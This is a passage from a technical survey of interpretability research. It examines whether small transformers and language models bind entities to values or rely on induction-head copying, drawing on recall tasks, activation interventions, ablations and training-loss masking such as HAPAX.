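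The team then changed the addresses to test whether the model's answer would change with them. When they placed the correct fact's address on a different fact's comma, the model's output was split between the two answers. When they also corrupted the address at the correct fact, the model switched to the other fact's answer. Its average logit difference went from 24.46 in favour of the correct answer to 24.49 in favour of the other one.

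This is the most direct evidence available for the question-order test, but it leaves gaps. The write-up reports no comparison model trained on questions in the stated order, so something other than the reversed order may have produced this circuit. It also doesn't report whether other facts in a prompt shared the entity or the relation in the question. If each entity began only one fact per prompt, a model could score 100% by matching the entity and ignoring the relation. The addresses did contain both the entity and the relation, but the intervention moved them together, so it can't show that the model needed the relation. The layout also never changed, so the address head might find its two words by their distance from the comma; prompts with rearranged facts would show whether it does.

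The project also tested sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool that splits a model's activations into many features in the hope that each has a clear meaning. Where the outputs of the first-layer heads come together, individual features identified the answers well (an average F1 score of 0.958, where 1 is perfect) but the addresses poorly (0.195). A linear probe on the same vectors recovered every address, so a researcher who looked for binding with sparse autoencoders alone could easily have missed it.

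### Joint recall

A better-known task makes the key ambiguous. Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention*, extended associative recall so that the same key has a different value in each context. They call the result joint recall and give this example:

A a 3 b 2 B b 4 a 1

Capital letters are contexts, small letters are keys and digits are values. Under A, a is 3 and b is 2. Under B, b is 4 and a is 1. If the contexts were Ana and Ben and the keys were city and job, this would be the four-fact prompt from the previous section with each name stated once instead of twice. The correct answers to the questions "B a ? b ? A b ? a ?" are 1, 4, 2 and 3.

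In the first question, "a" has already appeared before 3 and before 1, so strict induction is right with probability only $1/n_c$, where $n_c$ is the number of contexts. Two-token induction looks for "B a", which never occurs in the facts because B's block begins with "b". In the second question, the context isn't next to the key, so the model has to keep track of the fact that the questions are still about B.

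Copying by fixed distance also fails, because the 4 comes two tokens after B and the 1 comes four tokens after B, and the order of the keys varies. Joint recall therefore rules out a shortcut that the relation-first experiment allowed. But each value still comes right after its key, and each question still gives the context before the key, as the facts do, so a model can solve the task with an induction circuit that also checks the context.

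Zhan and colleagues use such a design in one of their proofs. The first layer records the latest context, key and value, overwriting each one when a new token of that type arrives. At the 1 in the example, the record is B, a, 1. The second layer finds the record whose context and key match the question and returns its value, which counts as binding under the definition used here.

They built the task to compare architectures, not to detect copying, and they didn't test a plain transformer on it. They used the recurrent models Mamba and Mamba-2, alone or with a limited form of attention. All models in the table below have two layers. The prompts had 5 to 16 contexts with 5 to 16 keys each, and a vocabulary of 16.

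| Addition to the model | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 36.6% |
| None, but twice the width | 34.5% | 59.2% |
| Attention to recent tokens only | 18.7% | 70.6% |
| Attention to tokens in the same hash bucket | 11.6% | 13.5% |
| Attention to a few high-scoring tokens | 36.6% | 60.1% |
| HAX (hash buckets and high-scoring tokens) | 38.0% | 74.3% |

HAX, the design that Zhan and colleagues propose, scored highest with both models, but even at its best it got about a quarter of the questions wrong.

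The lowest scores are hard to interpret. Suppose that the values are drawn evenly from the 16 tokens, as in the paper's theoretical analysis. A model that matched the key, ignored the context and picked one of that key's values at random would average about 16.4%, counting the times when another context happens to have the same value. A model that matched the context, ignored the key and picked one of that context's values at random would average the same, because the numbers of contexts and keys have the same range. Plain Mamba scored 16.3%, which fits either strategy. The wrong answers could distinguish the two, since they would come from the right key in one case and the right context in the other, but Zhan and colleagues report only accuracy.

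A model may also fail because it runs out of memory. A recurrent model provably needs at least $n \log_2 |V|$ bits of state to recall $n$ values drawn from a vocabulary of size $|V|$ without error. For a full table of 16 contexts and 16 keys, that is 1,024 bits. The bound depends only on how many values there are, so it would be the same for 256 ordinary key–value pairs with no contexts. Doubling the width, which gives a model more room to store facts, raised Mamba's score by 18 points and Mamba-2's by 23. These models probably failed partly for lack of storage, so a low score on joint recall is weak evidence that a model can't bind.

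The 70.6% for Mamba-2 with attention to recent tokens is puzzling for a different reason. This attention reaches back 64 tokens, while the list of facts is 55 to 528 tokens long. In the longer lists it can't look up most answers directly, so it presumably helps the recurrent part store the facts or find them again.

Zhan and colleagues also describe a version with several levels of context, as in a timetable where the right subject depends on the day, the time of day and the pupil. Each extra level multiplies the number of candidates that remain when a model matches only the key. They tested only the version with one level.

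### Answers that are not in the prompt

Another way to rule out copying is to ask the model for something the prompt doesn't contain. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) cut several time series into pieces and mixed the pieces together. A label at the start of each piece identifies its series. When a label reappears, its series resumes where it stopped, and the model has to predict the next observation.

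For example, a point moves around a circle in 40-degree steps, starting at 0 degrees, and has reached 80 degrees when another series interrupts. When the point's label returns, the correct prediction is 120 degrees, which does not appear in the prompt. Strict induction would output 0, because 0 followed the label the first time.

In the actual task, each observation $x_i$ is a vector of five numbers, and each series has its own fixed matrix $U$ that turns one observation into the next:

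$$x_{i+1} = U x_i.$$

The matrices are random and orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The labels are reassigned at random in every prompt, so the model has to infer their meaning from the context. The main model was a 12-layer transformer with 2.42 million parameters. To test recall, the researchers showed it up to 19 series of ten observations each, then repeated the label of one series and let that series continue.

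The label alone is enough to identify the series, so a model that relied on it throughout should learn to predict the first observation after it and the later ones at about the same time. Instead, predictions of the second and later observations improved early in training, while the error on the first stayed flat for much longer and then fell sharply. That fall began after about 15 million training examples with one series in the prompt, and closer to 25 million with five.

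Daniels and colleagues attribute the gap to a second way of finding the answer. Once the model has seen the first observation of the resumed series, it can work out which earlier series would have produced that observation and continue that series without using the label. It has only the label to use when predicting the first observation itself.

They tested this by changing the prompts. In one test, they replaced the final label with the label of a different series while the original series continued. Late in training, when the error on the first prediction would normally have fallen, it rose sharply. The later predictions barely changed. In another test, they built the series so that all of them reached the same point just after the final label. That point no longer showed which series had resumed, so the second prediction required the label. With two series, the error on that prediction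 was near 1, compared with about 0.01 on ordinary prompts, even though the correct label was in the prompt.

In a third test, the final label was one that hadn't appeared in the prompt. The model at first ignored it and continued the old series correctly. After about 30 million training examples, its second and third predictions abruptly got worse, as if it had begun to treat the data as a new series. The later predictions therefore do depend on the label to some extent, but the model can't use it to pick the right series.

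The researchers also pruned the model's connections to find small circuits that could make each prediction alone. Of the 32,936 connections, they kept 200 for predicting the first observation and 40 for the second, and the two circuits had none in common. Each circuit did far worse on the other's task. This supports two separate mechanisms, although the pruning used a single arrangement of series and a model from an earlier training run. Searching for the smallest working circuit can also leave out parts that the full model uses for both predictions.

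A similar gap appeared in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout training. Daniels and colleagues gave it two examples of English-to-Spanish translation, with the arbitrary labels "X:" and "Y:", and then a new phrase. Accuracy on the first token of the translation jumped at around 50,000 training steps, while accuracy on the second was higher and rose more gradually. The gap disappeared when the labels named the languages, so the model could already start a translation, but the arbitrary labels didn't prompt it to do so until later in training.

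This is a reason to score the first token of an answer separately in recall tests. If the answer is "New York" and the test supplies "New" before scoring "York", a model can get the second token right without having linked the city to the person, so an average over both tokens would overstate binding.

The series task is also limited as a test of binding, because one label is enough to identify the series and the model never has to combine two cues as it does in joint recall. The task rules out copying the answer, but the model can still find the source by matching a single token.

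### Retrieval to the left and to the right

Asking for the token *before* a match also rules out strict induction, but an equally simple circuit can do the task. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compared recall to the right and left of a match on strings of letters and digits. After the string "K M T Q" and a separator, the correct answer to the query T is Q in the rightward task and M in the leftward one.

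The ordinary induction circuit solves the rightward task. The leftward task uses the same previous-token head, which has recorded M at the position of T. A head that the researchers call an anti-induction head then attends to a position whose *token* is T and outputs the M recorded there. The only link either circuit needs between the two tokens is that they are neighbours.

A question that asks for the token to the left of a match can seem harder than it is. Suppose a tester shows a model "A 2 C 3 F 9", then gives the value 3 and asks for its key. An anti-induction head can produce the correct answer, C, so that answer doesn't show that the model has formed a flexible, two-way association between C and 3.

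In theory, the two directions are equally hard. Veitsman and colleagues analysed the tasks with a restricted programming language called C-RASP[pos]. If a program in this language can solve a task, a transformer that learns the task on short inputs will also solve it on longer ones, under a formal model of training. Whenever a rightward task has such a program, its leftward counterpart does too.

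Pretrained models nevertheless do better in the rightward direction. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7B and 32B) on strings of 10 to 50 characters. Every model found the rightward version of each task easier, at every length and with every prompt. This held even when the prompts contained only worked examples, so words such as "left" and "right" in the instructions can't be the cause. The researchers attribute the difference to training on ordinary text, which gives models more practice at continuing forwards and so leaves them with more and stronger induction heads than anti-induction heads.

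Fine-tuning supports this explanation. GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) was trained on each task separately with inputs of up to 100 tokens, then tested on inputs of 101 to 200. When the query character appeared only once in the string, accuracy was perfect in both directions. The gap therefore came from a lack of training on these tasks, at least in GPT-2, the only model fine-tuned.

The researchers also ablated the two kinds of head on a related task, copying a whole string forwards or backwards. Removing the induction heads ruined forward copying but did little to backward copying, and removing the anti-induction heads had the reverse effect. This held for both pretrained and fine-tuned models. The researchers didn't run the ablations on the single-token retrieval tasks.

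In one study, some tasks repeated the query character, so one match was not enough. The model had to return the neighbour of the character's first or last occurrence, depending on the task. According to the theory, transformers can learn the first-occurrence tasks in a way that generalises to longer inputs, but not the last-occurrence tasks. Pretrained models did poorly on both. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 made no errors on the first-occurrence tasks at the longer lengths, but it did make errors on the last-occurrence tasks.

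The same weakness shows up when models copy longer texts. Veitsman and colleagues asked pretrained models to reproduce paragraphs of about 500 tokens in scrambled placeholder Latin, so the models couldn't rely on meaning. Almost every error began just after a token that had more than one successor in the paragraph. A model that copies by matching only the current token would go wrong at these points. Matching two or more tokens would remove many of the ambiguities but not all, so the errors don't show how many tokens the models match.

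Given these results, a pretrained model that answers "Ana city" but fails on "city Ana" may not have bound the fact, or it may have bound it but had little practice using it in that direction. Fine-tuning the model on a few reversed questions, then testing it on entities and relations it hasn't seen reversed, could help distinguish the two. As described in the previous section, this could also teach the model a rule that fits only the new format.

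### Combining the prompt with stored knowledge

The Generalized Associative Recall benchmark was an earlier attempt to make recall harder, and it draws on both facts in the prompt and facts stored in the model's weights. Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, adapted ordinary associative recall by replacing exact matches with other relations. In one example, Madrid attracts Michael and Bangkok attracts John, and the prompt ends with "So John wants to go to a city of". The model has to take Bangkok from the prompt and Thailand from its weights. Copying may well supply Bangkok, but it can't supply Thailand, which isn't in the prompt.

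The benchmark has 384 tasks, and GPT-4 averaged 71.5% on them. Its accuracy fell below 40% when the statement was negative and both the lookup and the answer required a relation other than sameness. Changing the word order, such as putting the city before the person as in the Madrid example, made much less difference. This suggests that large models of that generation could find a value on either side of its key. It isn't evidence that they had bound anything in a new way, since "Bangkok attracts John" can be solved by looking left from "John". The models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have picked the wrong city, or picked the right city and failed to name its country.

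### The same score by different routes

Even a perfect score on a well-designed task can come from more than one mechanism. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* studies a symbolic version of indirect object identification, in which the model must give the name that hasn't been repeated. For example, if John and Mary go to a shop and Mary gives a drink to someone, the answer is John. A model with one layer and two heads was always right. It can't have used the standard induction circuit, which takes two layers. Instead, one head added evidence and the other provided a contrast. A model with two layers and one head in each did about as well by passing information from the first layer to the second, so accuracy alone wouldn't distinguish the two models.

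Models with the same design can differ too. In *Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers*, a personal research page on models trained to look up keys and values, a retrieval step in the second layer was the most stable feature across training runs. The heads that carried it out varied between runs, and the signs of the mechanism didn't emerge in a fixed order. So a head responsible for recall in one model may do something else in a copy trained from a different random start.

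Ordinary inputs may not show whether a model relies on position or content, because both strategies usually lead to the same token. In the chatbot experiments of *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, only repetitive inputs revealed a reliance on matching earlier text. Of the models trained on different amounts of repetition, only one, trained on a moderate amount, still preferred position to content at the longest context tested. Telling the strategies apart requires an input on which they lead to different tokens, or a change to the model's activations that affects only one of them.

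## Interventions that show where a small transformer stores an association

Interchange interventions can show whether a model linked a key to its value while reading the facts, or only searched for the value when it reached the question. The researcher replaces an internal activation with the one the model computed for a different input, then lets the rest of the network run as usual. If the output changes, the original output depended on something in that activation.

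### Corrupting a key and restoring one vector

Take the recall prompt "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the right answer is 3. Arora, Rathi and colleagues test a two-layer model on prompts like this in four steps:

1. They run the model on the original prompt and save the vector at each position as it enters the second layer.
2. They change the key, so that the prompt becomes, for example, "A 2 K 3 F 9 D 1 C". The final C no longer has an earlier match, and the probability of 3 drops.
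3. They run the corrupted prompt again, but at one position they put back the vector saved from the original prompt.
4. They measure how much of the lost probability returns.

In the first version of their paper, from May 2025, Arora and colleagues express the result as an attribution score:

$$\text{Attrib} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

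Each $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. A score of 1 means that restoring the one vector fully recovered this probability, and 0 means that it had no effect.

The two prompts differ only at the key. At every later position the token is the same in both, so the saved vector can differ from the corrupted one only in what the first layer brought over from the key. What a recovery implies depends on the position:

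- If the answer returns when they restore the value position (the 3), the first layer had already written something about C there, and the second layer used it to find the 3. Arora and colleagues call this induction.
- If it returns at the query position (the final C), the first layer had already gathered what the model needed at the end of the prompt. They call this direct retrieval by the first layer.
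- If it returns at the key position, the information was still sitting at the key when the second layer began, so the second layer did the linking and the lookup together.

Recovery at the query position would need a different explanation in a plain transformer. The first layer can't pick out the 3 from the final C, but it can find the earlier C and copy that token's position to the end of the prompt. The second layer then attends to the token after the earlier C. The Alignment Forum post *some common confusion about induction heads* calls this alternative pointer arithmetic. It needs two layers, like the usual circuit, but never stores the key at the value's position.

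If no single position restores the answer, the association might be spread over several positions or stored at a token the researcher didn't test. The model in the relation-first experiment, described in the previous section, stored each fact's address at the comma after the fact, so a test of only the key, value and query positions would have missed it.

### Associative recall

Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models on associative recall with 32 key-value pairs per prompt and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, with separate tokens for keys and values. Each prompt ended with a divider and one question. The attention models had one head per layer, and their width (the length of each vector) ranged from 16 to 256.

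At widths of 32 and above, the attention models answered with 100% accuracy. Corrupting the key cut the probability of the right answer to between 4.8% and 6.0%, not far above the 3% expected from picking one of the 32 values at random. Only restoring the value position brought that probability back up. The table gives the probability of the right answer at width 256, with four other architectures for comparison. Based combines short convolutions with linear attention, and DeltaNet is another form of linear attention.

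| Architecture | Original prompt | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

The attention result holds across a range of learning rates. The May 2025 version pooled models trained at different rates and excluded those whose answers hardly depended on the key. Nearly all of the remaining attention models had an attribution score of 100% at the value. Attention models with only one layer failed the task, as expected if the mechanism takes two steps.

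Recovery at the key position was rare. The clearest case was a Mamba model of width 32, where restoring the key raised the probability from 3.2% to 70.9%, close to the original 74.4%.

The Mamba results also show that the conclusion can depend heavily on where in the network the researcher intervenes. In the January 2026 version, Arora and colleagues intervened inside the layers, on the output of Mamba's short convolution, and found a stored link between key and value. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task, the convolution carried the key's information to the *next* key (from C to F in the example), and the rest of the same layer then did the retrieval. A researcher who intervened only between layers would miss this link, because recovery would appear at the query position and suggest that Mamba never stores one. One-layer Mamba models support this account, since at width 256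 they were slightly more accurate than two-layer ones (96.25% against 91.25%).

For the attention models, the intervention confirms the circuit that strict induction predicts. It doesn't yet distinguish that circuit from a more flexible mechanism, because each value in this task comes right after its key. The attention models depend on position here. When Arora and colleagues trained one of width 256 without position embeddings, which encode where each token is in the input, its accuracy was only 5.62%.

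### Associative Treecall

In Associative Treecall, the distance between key and value varies. Arora and colleagues introduced it as a closer match to sentences such as "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", which should continue with "John". A model could link John to chicken by counting words, but the count would be wrong for "John had some chicken" or "John decided to have chicken".

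The prompts come from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for rewriting categories as strings of categories and letters. When a category has several rules, the generator picks one at random with fixed probabilities. Every rule ends in a letter, and that letter is the parent of everything else the rule produces. Take two invented rules, with the categories in capitals:

$$S \to f\;X\;h, \qquad X \to g\;k$$

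Starting from $S$, the generator writes "f X h" and then replaces X to get "f g k h". In this string, h is the parent of both f and k, and k, the head of the phrase that replaced X, is the parent of g. The model receives the string, a divider and one letter, and has to output that letter's parent. When that letter is f, the right answer is h, while strict induction outputs g, the letter after f.

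In the main experiment, the grammar had 40 categories, 20 letters, up to five rules per category and up to five symbols per rule. Rules couldn't lead back to the same category. Letters could repeat within a string, and a question about a repeated letter referred to its last occurrence. All models were trained and tested on strings from the same grammar.

A two-layer attention model with a width of 256 reached 96.25% accuracy. After Arora and colleagues corrupted the child's letter in the string, restoring the vector at the parent recovered most of the lost performance. The first layer had therefore moved information about the child to its parent, even though the distance between them varied. The task became harder for attention as the distances grew. In the May 2025 version, with rules of up to ten symbols, attention reached 80.94% accuracy at the same width, while Mamba reached 92.19%.

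Adjacent copying still earns some credit in this task. The last child in any rule ends up directly before its parent, as k does before h, so strict induction answers questions about last children correctly. Arora and colleagues sampled questions so that parents with many children weren't asked about more often than parents with few. If no letter repeated, and if rules with one, two, three and four children were equally common, the answer would follow the questioned letter in

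$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4}\right) \approx 52\%$$

of questions. This is a rough estimate from the design, and repeated letters would change it. It does mean that a Treecall score of 50% would be weak evidence of anything beyond strict induction, while 96.25% is well out of its reach. Breaking the score down by the distance between child and parent would make the test much sharper.

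### Why accuracy survives a corrupted key

In associative recall, where the pairings are random, corrupting the key leaves the model with little better than a random guess. In Treecall, the models still scored well above zero. Its grammar makes some parents much more likely than others for a given child. Each category has its own preferences among the possible parent letters, which all its rules share and which stay fixed throughout training and testing. A model that has learned that f usually has h as its parent can answer h without finding f in the string.

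A one-layer attention model can't form the induction circuit, which links child and parent in one layer and looks up the link in another. It fails at associative recall, yet at width 256 it reached 74.69% on Treecall, which is most of the two-layer model's score. The drop in probability after the key is corrupted is therefore a better measure than raw accuracy of how much a model relies on the input string.

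Arora and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly. They split the possible child–parent pairs, using 80% as questions and answers in training and keeping the other 20% for the test. An attention model of width 256 got 95.62% on familiar pairs and 68.12% on held-out ones. Training had never rewarded the model for the held-out pairings, and a memorised list would have favoured other answers. The held-out accuracy is therefore the best behavioural evidence that the attention model finds parents in the string, although strict induction could still have produced some of the correct answers. The 27.5-point drop also suggests that stored pairings contributed substantially to its accuracy on familiar questions. The interventions gave largely the same pattern on both sets.

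The researchers had also hoped to ask harder questions about the trees. They first asked models to name a letter's rightmost sibling, meaning the last child of the same parent. Nearly every model scored above 80%, including most with a single layer. The rules often fix which siblings appear together, and the rightmost sibling can be the letter in the question. The researchers suggest asking for the grandparent instead, since it is always at a different position further to the right and a rule never fixes it the way it can fix siblings.

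### Is retrieval by content still induction?

Arora and colleagues call the Treecall mechanism induction because it has the same two steps as the circuit for associative recall. One layer stores the key at the value, and a later layer matches the question to what is stored there. They conclude that induction is "highly general" and needn't depend on position. In the May 2025 version of their paper, they wrote that a single attention head can implement such a position-independent association. In the January 2026 version, they said only that the idea was worth studying. There they also count Mamba's storage at the next key as induction, because it has an association step and a retrieval step.

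Under the narrow definition, a head that outputs h for f isn't doing induction, since g is the token that followed f. But Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) also use the term more broadly. In *HeadVis*, they define an induction head as one for which the earlier match "only needs to match fuzzily". They found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, that match words across languages or match "aunt" with "uncle". One head followed rhymes in a poem. At "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream", because both words have the same vowel sound. Only the matching was fuzzy, and the head copied the line break literally.

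The rhyming head is a different extension from the one in Treecall. It loosens what counts as a match but still copies what came right after it, while the Treecall models match the letter exactly and allow the answer to be elsewhere. Gaussian Match-and-Copy, which Gonon and colleagues also present as a test of induction, is like the rhyming head because it loosens only the match.

Part of the disagreement comes from two older definitions of an induction head. The post *some common confusion about induction heads* separates the mechanistic definition, which refers to the two-head circuit, from the behavioural one, which refers to what a head does on repeated random tokens. Heads that pass the behavioural test can have quite different jobs on ordinary text. In the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification, two heads that output names and two that help to identify the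 repeated name all rank in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying. The post also reports heads in the same model that depend heavily on distant context but score low as induction heads. The claim about Treecall is mechanistic. It concerns where the information goes and doesn't imply that the same heads would copy successors on repeated random tokens.

Arora and colleagues describe Treecall as a way to study how models implement binding, and there is a reasonable case for this. The model stores the link before it sees the question, and can do so over varying distances. The string's structure determines which letter is the parent, so the first layer has to use more than the identity of the neighbouring token. The mechanism also works, though somewhat less well, on pairs that never appeared as questions and answers in training.

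The first objection is that each Treecall question contains only one cue. Binding here means finding a value from both an entity and a relation, but every Treecall question asks for the same relation, so the model never has to choose between, for example, a letter's parent and its first sibling. The question also repeats the child's letter exactly, and the parent always comes after the child in the string. A head that gathers earlier letters at each likely parent, followed by one that matches the question against them, might therefore answer many questions correctly without representing what kind of link connects the letters.

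The intervention can't settle this either, because it restores the whole vector at the parent. The result shows that the vector contains information about the child that the second layer needs, but not whether the model has stored "f is my child" or only "f came earlier in this phrase". Treecall seems to establish that a small transformer can store an association even when the distance between the associated tokens varies. That rules out adjacent copying as a full explanation, but the mechanism is still match-and-copy, and evidence for binding by relation is missing. Testing two relations in the same grammar, with a token in the question to indicate which one to use, would provide some of that evidence.

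### Following assignments in a program

The programs that Wu and colleagues used bring the task closer to binding in another way, because the model has to use the result of one lookup in the next. A shortened program might contain these lines:

> b = 8
> q = b
> z = q
> #z:

The answer is 8, which takes three steps to reach. Strict induction would copy the token after z, which is an equals sign rather than a number. In the full 17-line programs, about 70% of assignments refer to another variable, and the generator is more likely to extend chains that are already long, so the distractor chains are long too. Without long distractor chains, early models learned to give the number attached to the longest chain.

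The model had 37.8 million parameters and trained on 450,000 programs. Its accuracy rose in three phases:

| Phase | Training steps | Accuracy | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0–800 | about 12% | Output a digit, but not the right one |
| Early lines | 1,200–14,000 | rising to 56% | Favoured numbers from the first two lines |
| Following assignments | 34,000–105,400 | rising to over 99.9% | Answered correctly wherever the number was |

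Six training runs with different random seeds all went through these phases.

To trace the answer through the network, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the relevant chain, for instance from 8 to 3, and ran the model on the original and changed programs. They then copied one vector from the changed run into the original run and checked whether the output became 3. If it did, the vector must carry information about that particular number, because it made the model produce a different answer. In Arora and colleagues' test, a vector could restore the right answer by supplying anything the model needs.

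When the answer was on the first line, the number usually took the shortcut described earlier. It reached the final colon within the first couple of layers, and replacing the vector there changed the answer in over 80% of such programs throughout training. When the answer was further down, the number moved along the chain. In the example, it would move from the 8 to the b in "q = b", then to the q in "z = q", and then to the question. This movement appeared in layers 6 to 9 and developed later in training, first for short chains and then for longer ones. It gradually replaced the shortcut for answers on the second line.

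The team also replaced the output of single heads, using only programs where the early-lines rule fails. One head in layer 6 was mainly responsible for the first step of a chain, and three heads in layers 7 to 9 were responsible for the second and third. One of these three took part in both steps, which suggests that the model represents a variable in much the same way at any point in the chain. The evidence is weaker for the longest chains. In programs with four steps, replacing single vectors stopped having a detectable effect partway along the chain, although the model answered these programs correctly.

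Tests on unfamiliar programs are consistent with this division between the two routes. The model had only seen chains of up to four steps, but it remained accurate on chains of up to 13 when the answer wasn't on one of the first two lines. It also handled programs of 2 to 25 lines when the answer was on line 2 or later. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply in programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, because the shortcut was tied to the training length. So a model can have a general method for following assignments and still fail on an easy question because a shortcut it learned earlier determines the answer instead.

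In another intervention, Wu and colleagues examined how the model stores a single assignment. In the vector at the token to the right of the equals sign, they found one small set of directions that carried the number and another that carried the variable's name. Swapping only the number's directions between programs changed the output as predicted 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the name's directions did so 87.08% of the time. The name and value are therefore stored in separable form at the value's position, which is also where the attention models in associative recall store their keys. Unlike restoring a whole vector, these swaps show that the model uses the two parts of the association separately.

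The team did not find the complete table of variables and values it had expected at the end of each line. The best linear probe recovered only 30.87% of the assigned values there, and the full table in 8.90% of cases. A probe's failure at one position is weak evidence that a model has not bound its variables. In this model, the bindings seem to be spread across the right-hand sides of the lines, and the model moves only the information needed to answer the question.

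The high accuracy is unlikely to come from memorised combinations. Wu and colleagues trained a new model without 10% of the variable–number combinations, and it did about as well on them as the original model. Like simpler tests, the programs have the weakness that each value is always two places after its name. The model could therefore use this fixed layout for any single step, though not to join several steps. The programs also use only one relation, equality, so they test whether the model binds names to values, but not whether it binds entities to values through different relations.

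### Comparing items that never appeared together

Another way to expose copying is to train a model on questions it can answer by matching, then ask it for an unstated conclusion. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* using transitive inference, a classic psychology task. If A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C.

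Each prompt used a new random ranking of seven images of handwritten characters. It listed every pair of neighbours in the ranking, in both orders, and labelled each pair +1 if the first image was larger in the ranking and −1 if it was smaller. The model then had to give the label of a question pair, which in training always came from the list. Since each pair was a single token followed by its label, a model could score perfectly in training by strict induction, without working out the ranking.

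The two-layer attention model apparently learned this. It did well on neighbours but showed no transitive inference on pairs further apart in the ranking, such as B and D. The exceptions were pairs that included A or G, but these don't require inference. A, for example, appears in only one comparison and is always the larger, so the model can learn that it beats everything. Because of these two items, an average over all the new pairs would have wrongly suggested some transitive reasoning. Adding the feedforward blocks of a standard transformer didn't help.

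The new pairs show which rule the model learned. The training questions were equally consistent with a relation that isn't transitive, so they gave the model no basis for combining the comparisons, and the result doesn't show that it is unable to combine them.

Geerts and colleagues checked for the induction circuit by measuring each second-layer head's *induction strength*, the attention it paid to the correct label minus its average attention to the wrong ones. The scores rose sharply when the loss dropped, after about 12,000 training steps. The researchers then ablated the heads one at a time. Removing head 4 seriously hurt performance, although its induction strength was low. The other heads, including those with high scores, made little difference when removed.

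The induction heads mattered despite this result. When the researchers removed every head in the layer except head 4 and one other, accuracy depended closely on the other head's induction strength. The high-scoring heads had been compensating for each other's removal, and the model needed at least one of them in addition to head 4, which seems to pass on information that the others depend on. Ablating one head at a time can therefore miss a mechanism that has spare copies, and a low induction score doesn't mean that a head is irrelevant to copying.

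The same architecture could do transitive inference after different training. When the training questions included pairs further apart in the ranking, the model learned to answer them from the prompt. A model trained with the same ranking in every prompt stored that ranking in its weights and also answered correctly about pairs that were never compared. It was more accurate the further apart two items were, as people and animals tend to be.

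Geerts and colleagues first trained a model on a task without rankings, in which it inferred a new linear function each time from examples in the prompt. They then gave it the ranking task with no further training. It made transitive inferences and again did better on more distant pairs. They think training on linear regression favors representing each item as a single number. Comparisons between numbers are transitive, so the model can then rank pairs it hasn't seen. The attention patterns fit this explanation, since the model lacked the copying model's previous-token and induction heads and spread its attention over many positions.

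## Training models with less or more reward for copying

Ablating a head in a finished model can show that the model depends on that head, but not what the model would have learned without it. To find that out, researchers have to change the training. If recall depends on copying, rewarding copying less during training should make a model worse at recall, and rewarding it more should make it better.

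The reward here is a lower training loss. At each position $t$, the model gives the correct token $x_t$ a probability $p(x_t)$, and the loss at that position is $-\log p(x_t)$. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. Researchers can remove the reward for predicting a token by leaving its position out of the average, or increase the reward by giving that position extra weight.

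Changing the reward for copying strongly affects induction heads. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reweighted the tokens that fit the induction pattern in the training text of a 3-million-parameter model. Lowering these tokens' weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while raising it made the heads form sooner and reach higher prefix-matching scores. It is harder to tell whether recall also changes.

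### Removing the reward: HAPAX

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, compared two models with 1 billion parameters, trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens from the same starting weights. The ordinary model's loss covered every token. The other model's loss left out any token that completed a pair of adjacent tokens already seen in the same context. They call this method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The positions left out are

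$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}.$$

In the text "Ana met Ben. Then Ana met Cara.", the second "met" doesn't count towards the loss, because "Ana met" has already appeared. "Cara" and the second "Ana" do count, because "met Cara" and "Then Ana" are new. The model still reads the tokens that don't count and can attend to them.

The mask covered 31.7% of the training tokens. Most of the repeated pairs probably had little to do with facts, since even a common pair such as "of the" counts as a repeat the second time it appears. Lindqvist and Orvieto counted only repeats of rare pairs, in a different corpus, and found that these made up 1.7% of tokens.

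HAPAX also penalizes strict induction, besides removing the reward for it. At "Cara" in the example, strict induction wrongly predicts "Ben", and the error counts toward the loss. Throughout the text, the mask removes from the loss only the tokens that strict induction would predict correctly, so its errors still count. Strict induction therefore never lowers the loss and often raises it, so training discourages the model from using it.

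The mask does not remove the reward for other kinds of match-and-copy. If a prompt contains "Ana city Oslo" and later "city Ana Oslo", the second "Oslo" still counts toward the loss, because "Ana Oslo" is a new pair. HAPAX would therefore be a useful way to train a small transformer on reversed questions, though Şahin and colleagues applied it to ordinary text.

In the copying test, each model received 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and had to predict the 25th. At the end of training, HAPAX's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. HAPAX also had fewer strong induction heads. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them in a burst early in training. In HAPAX only one did, and it developed gradually.

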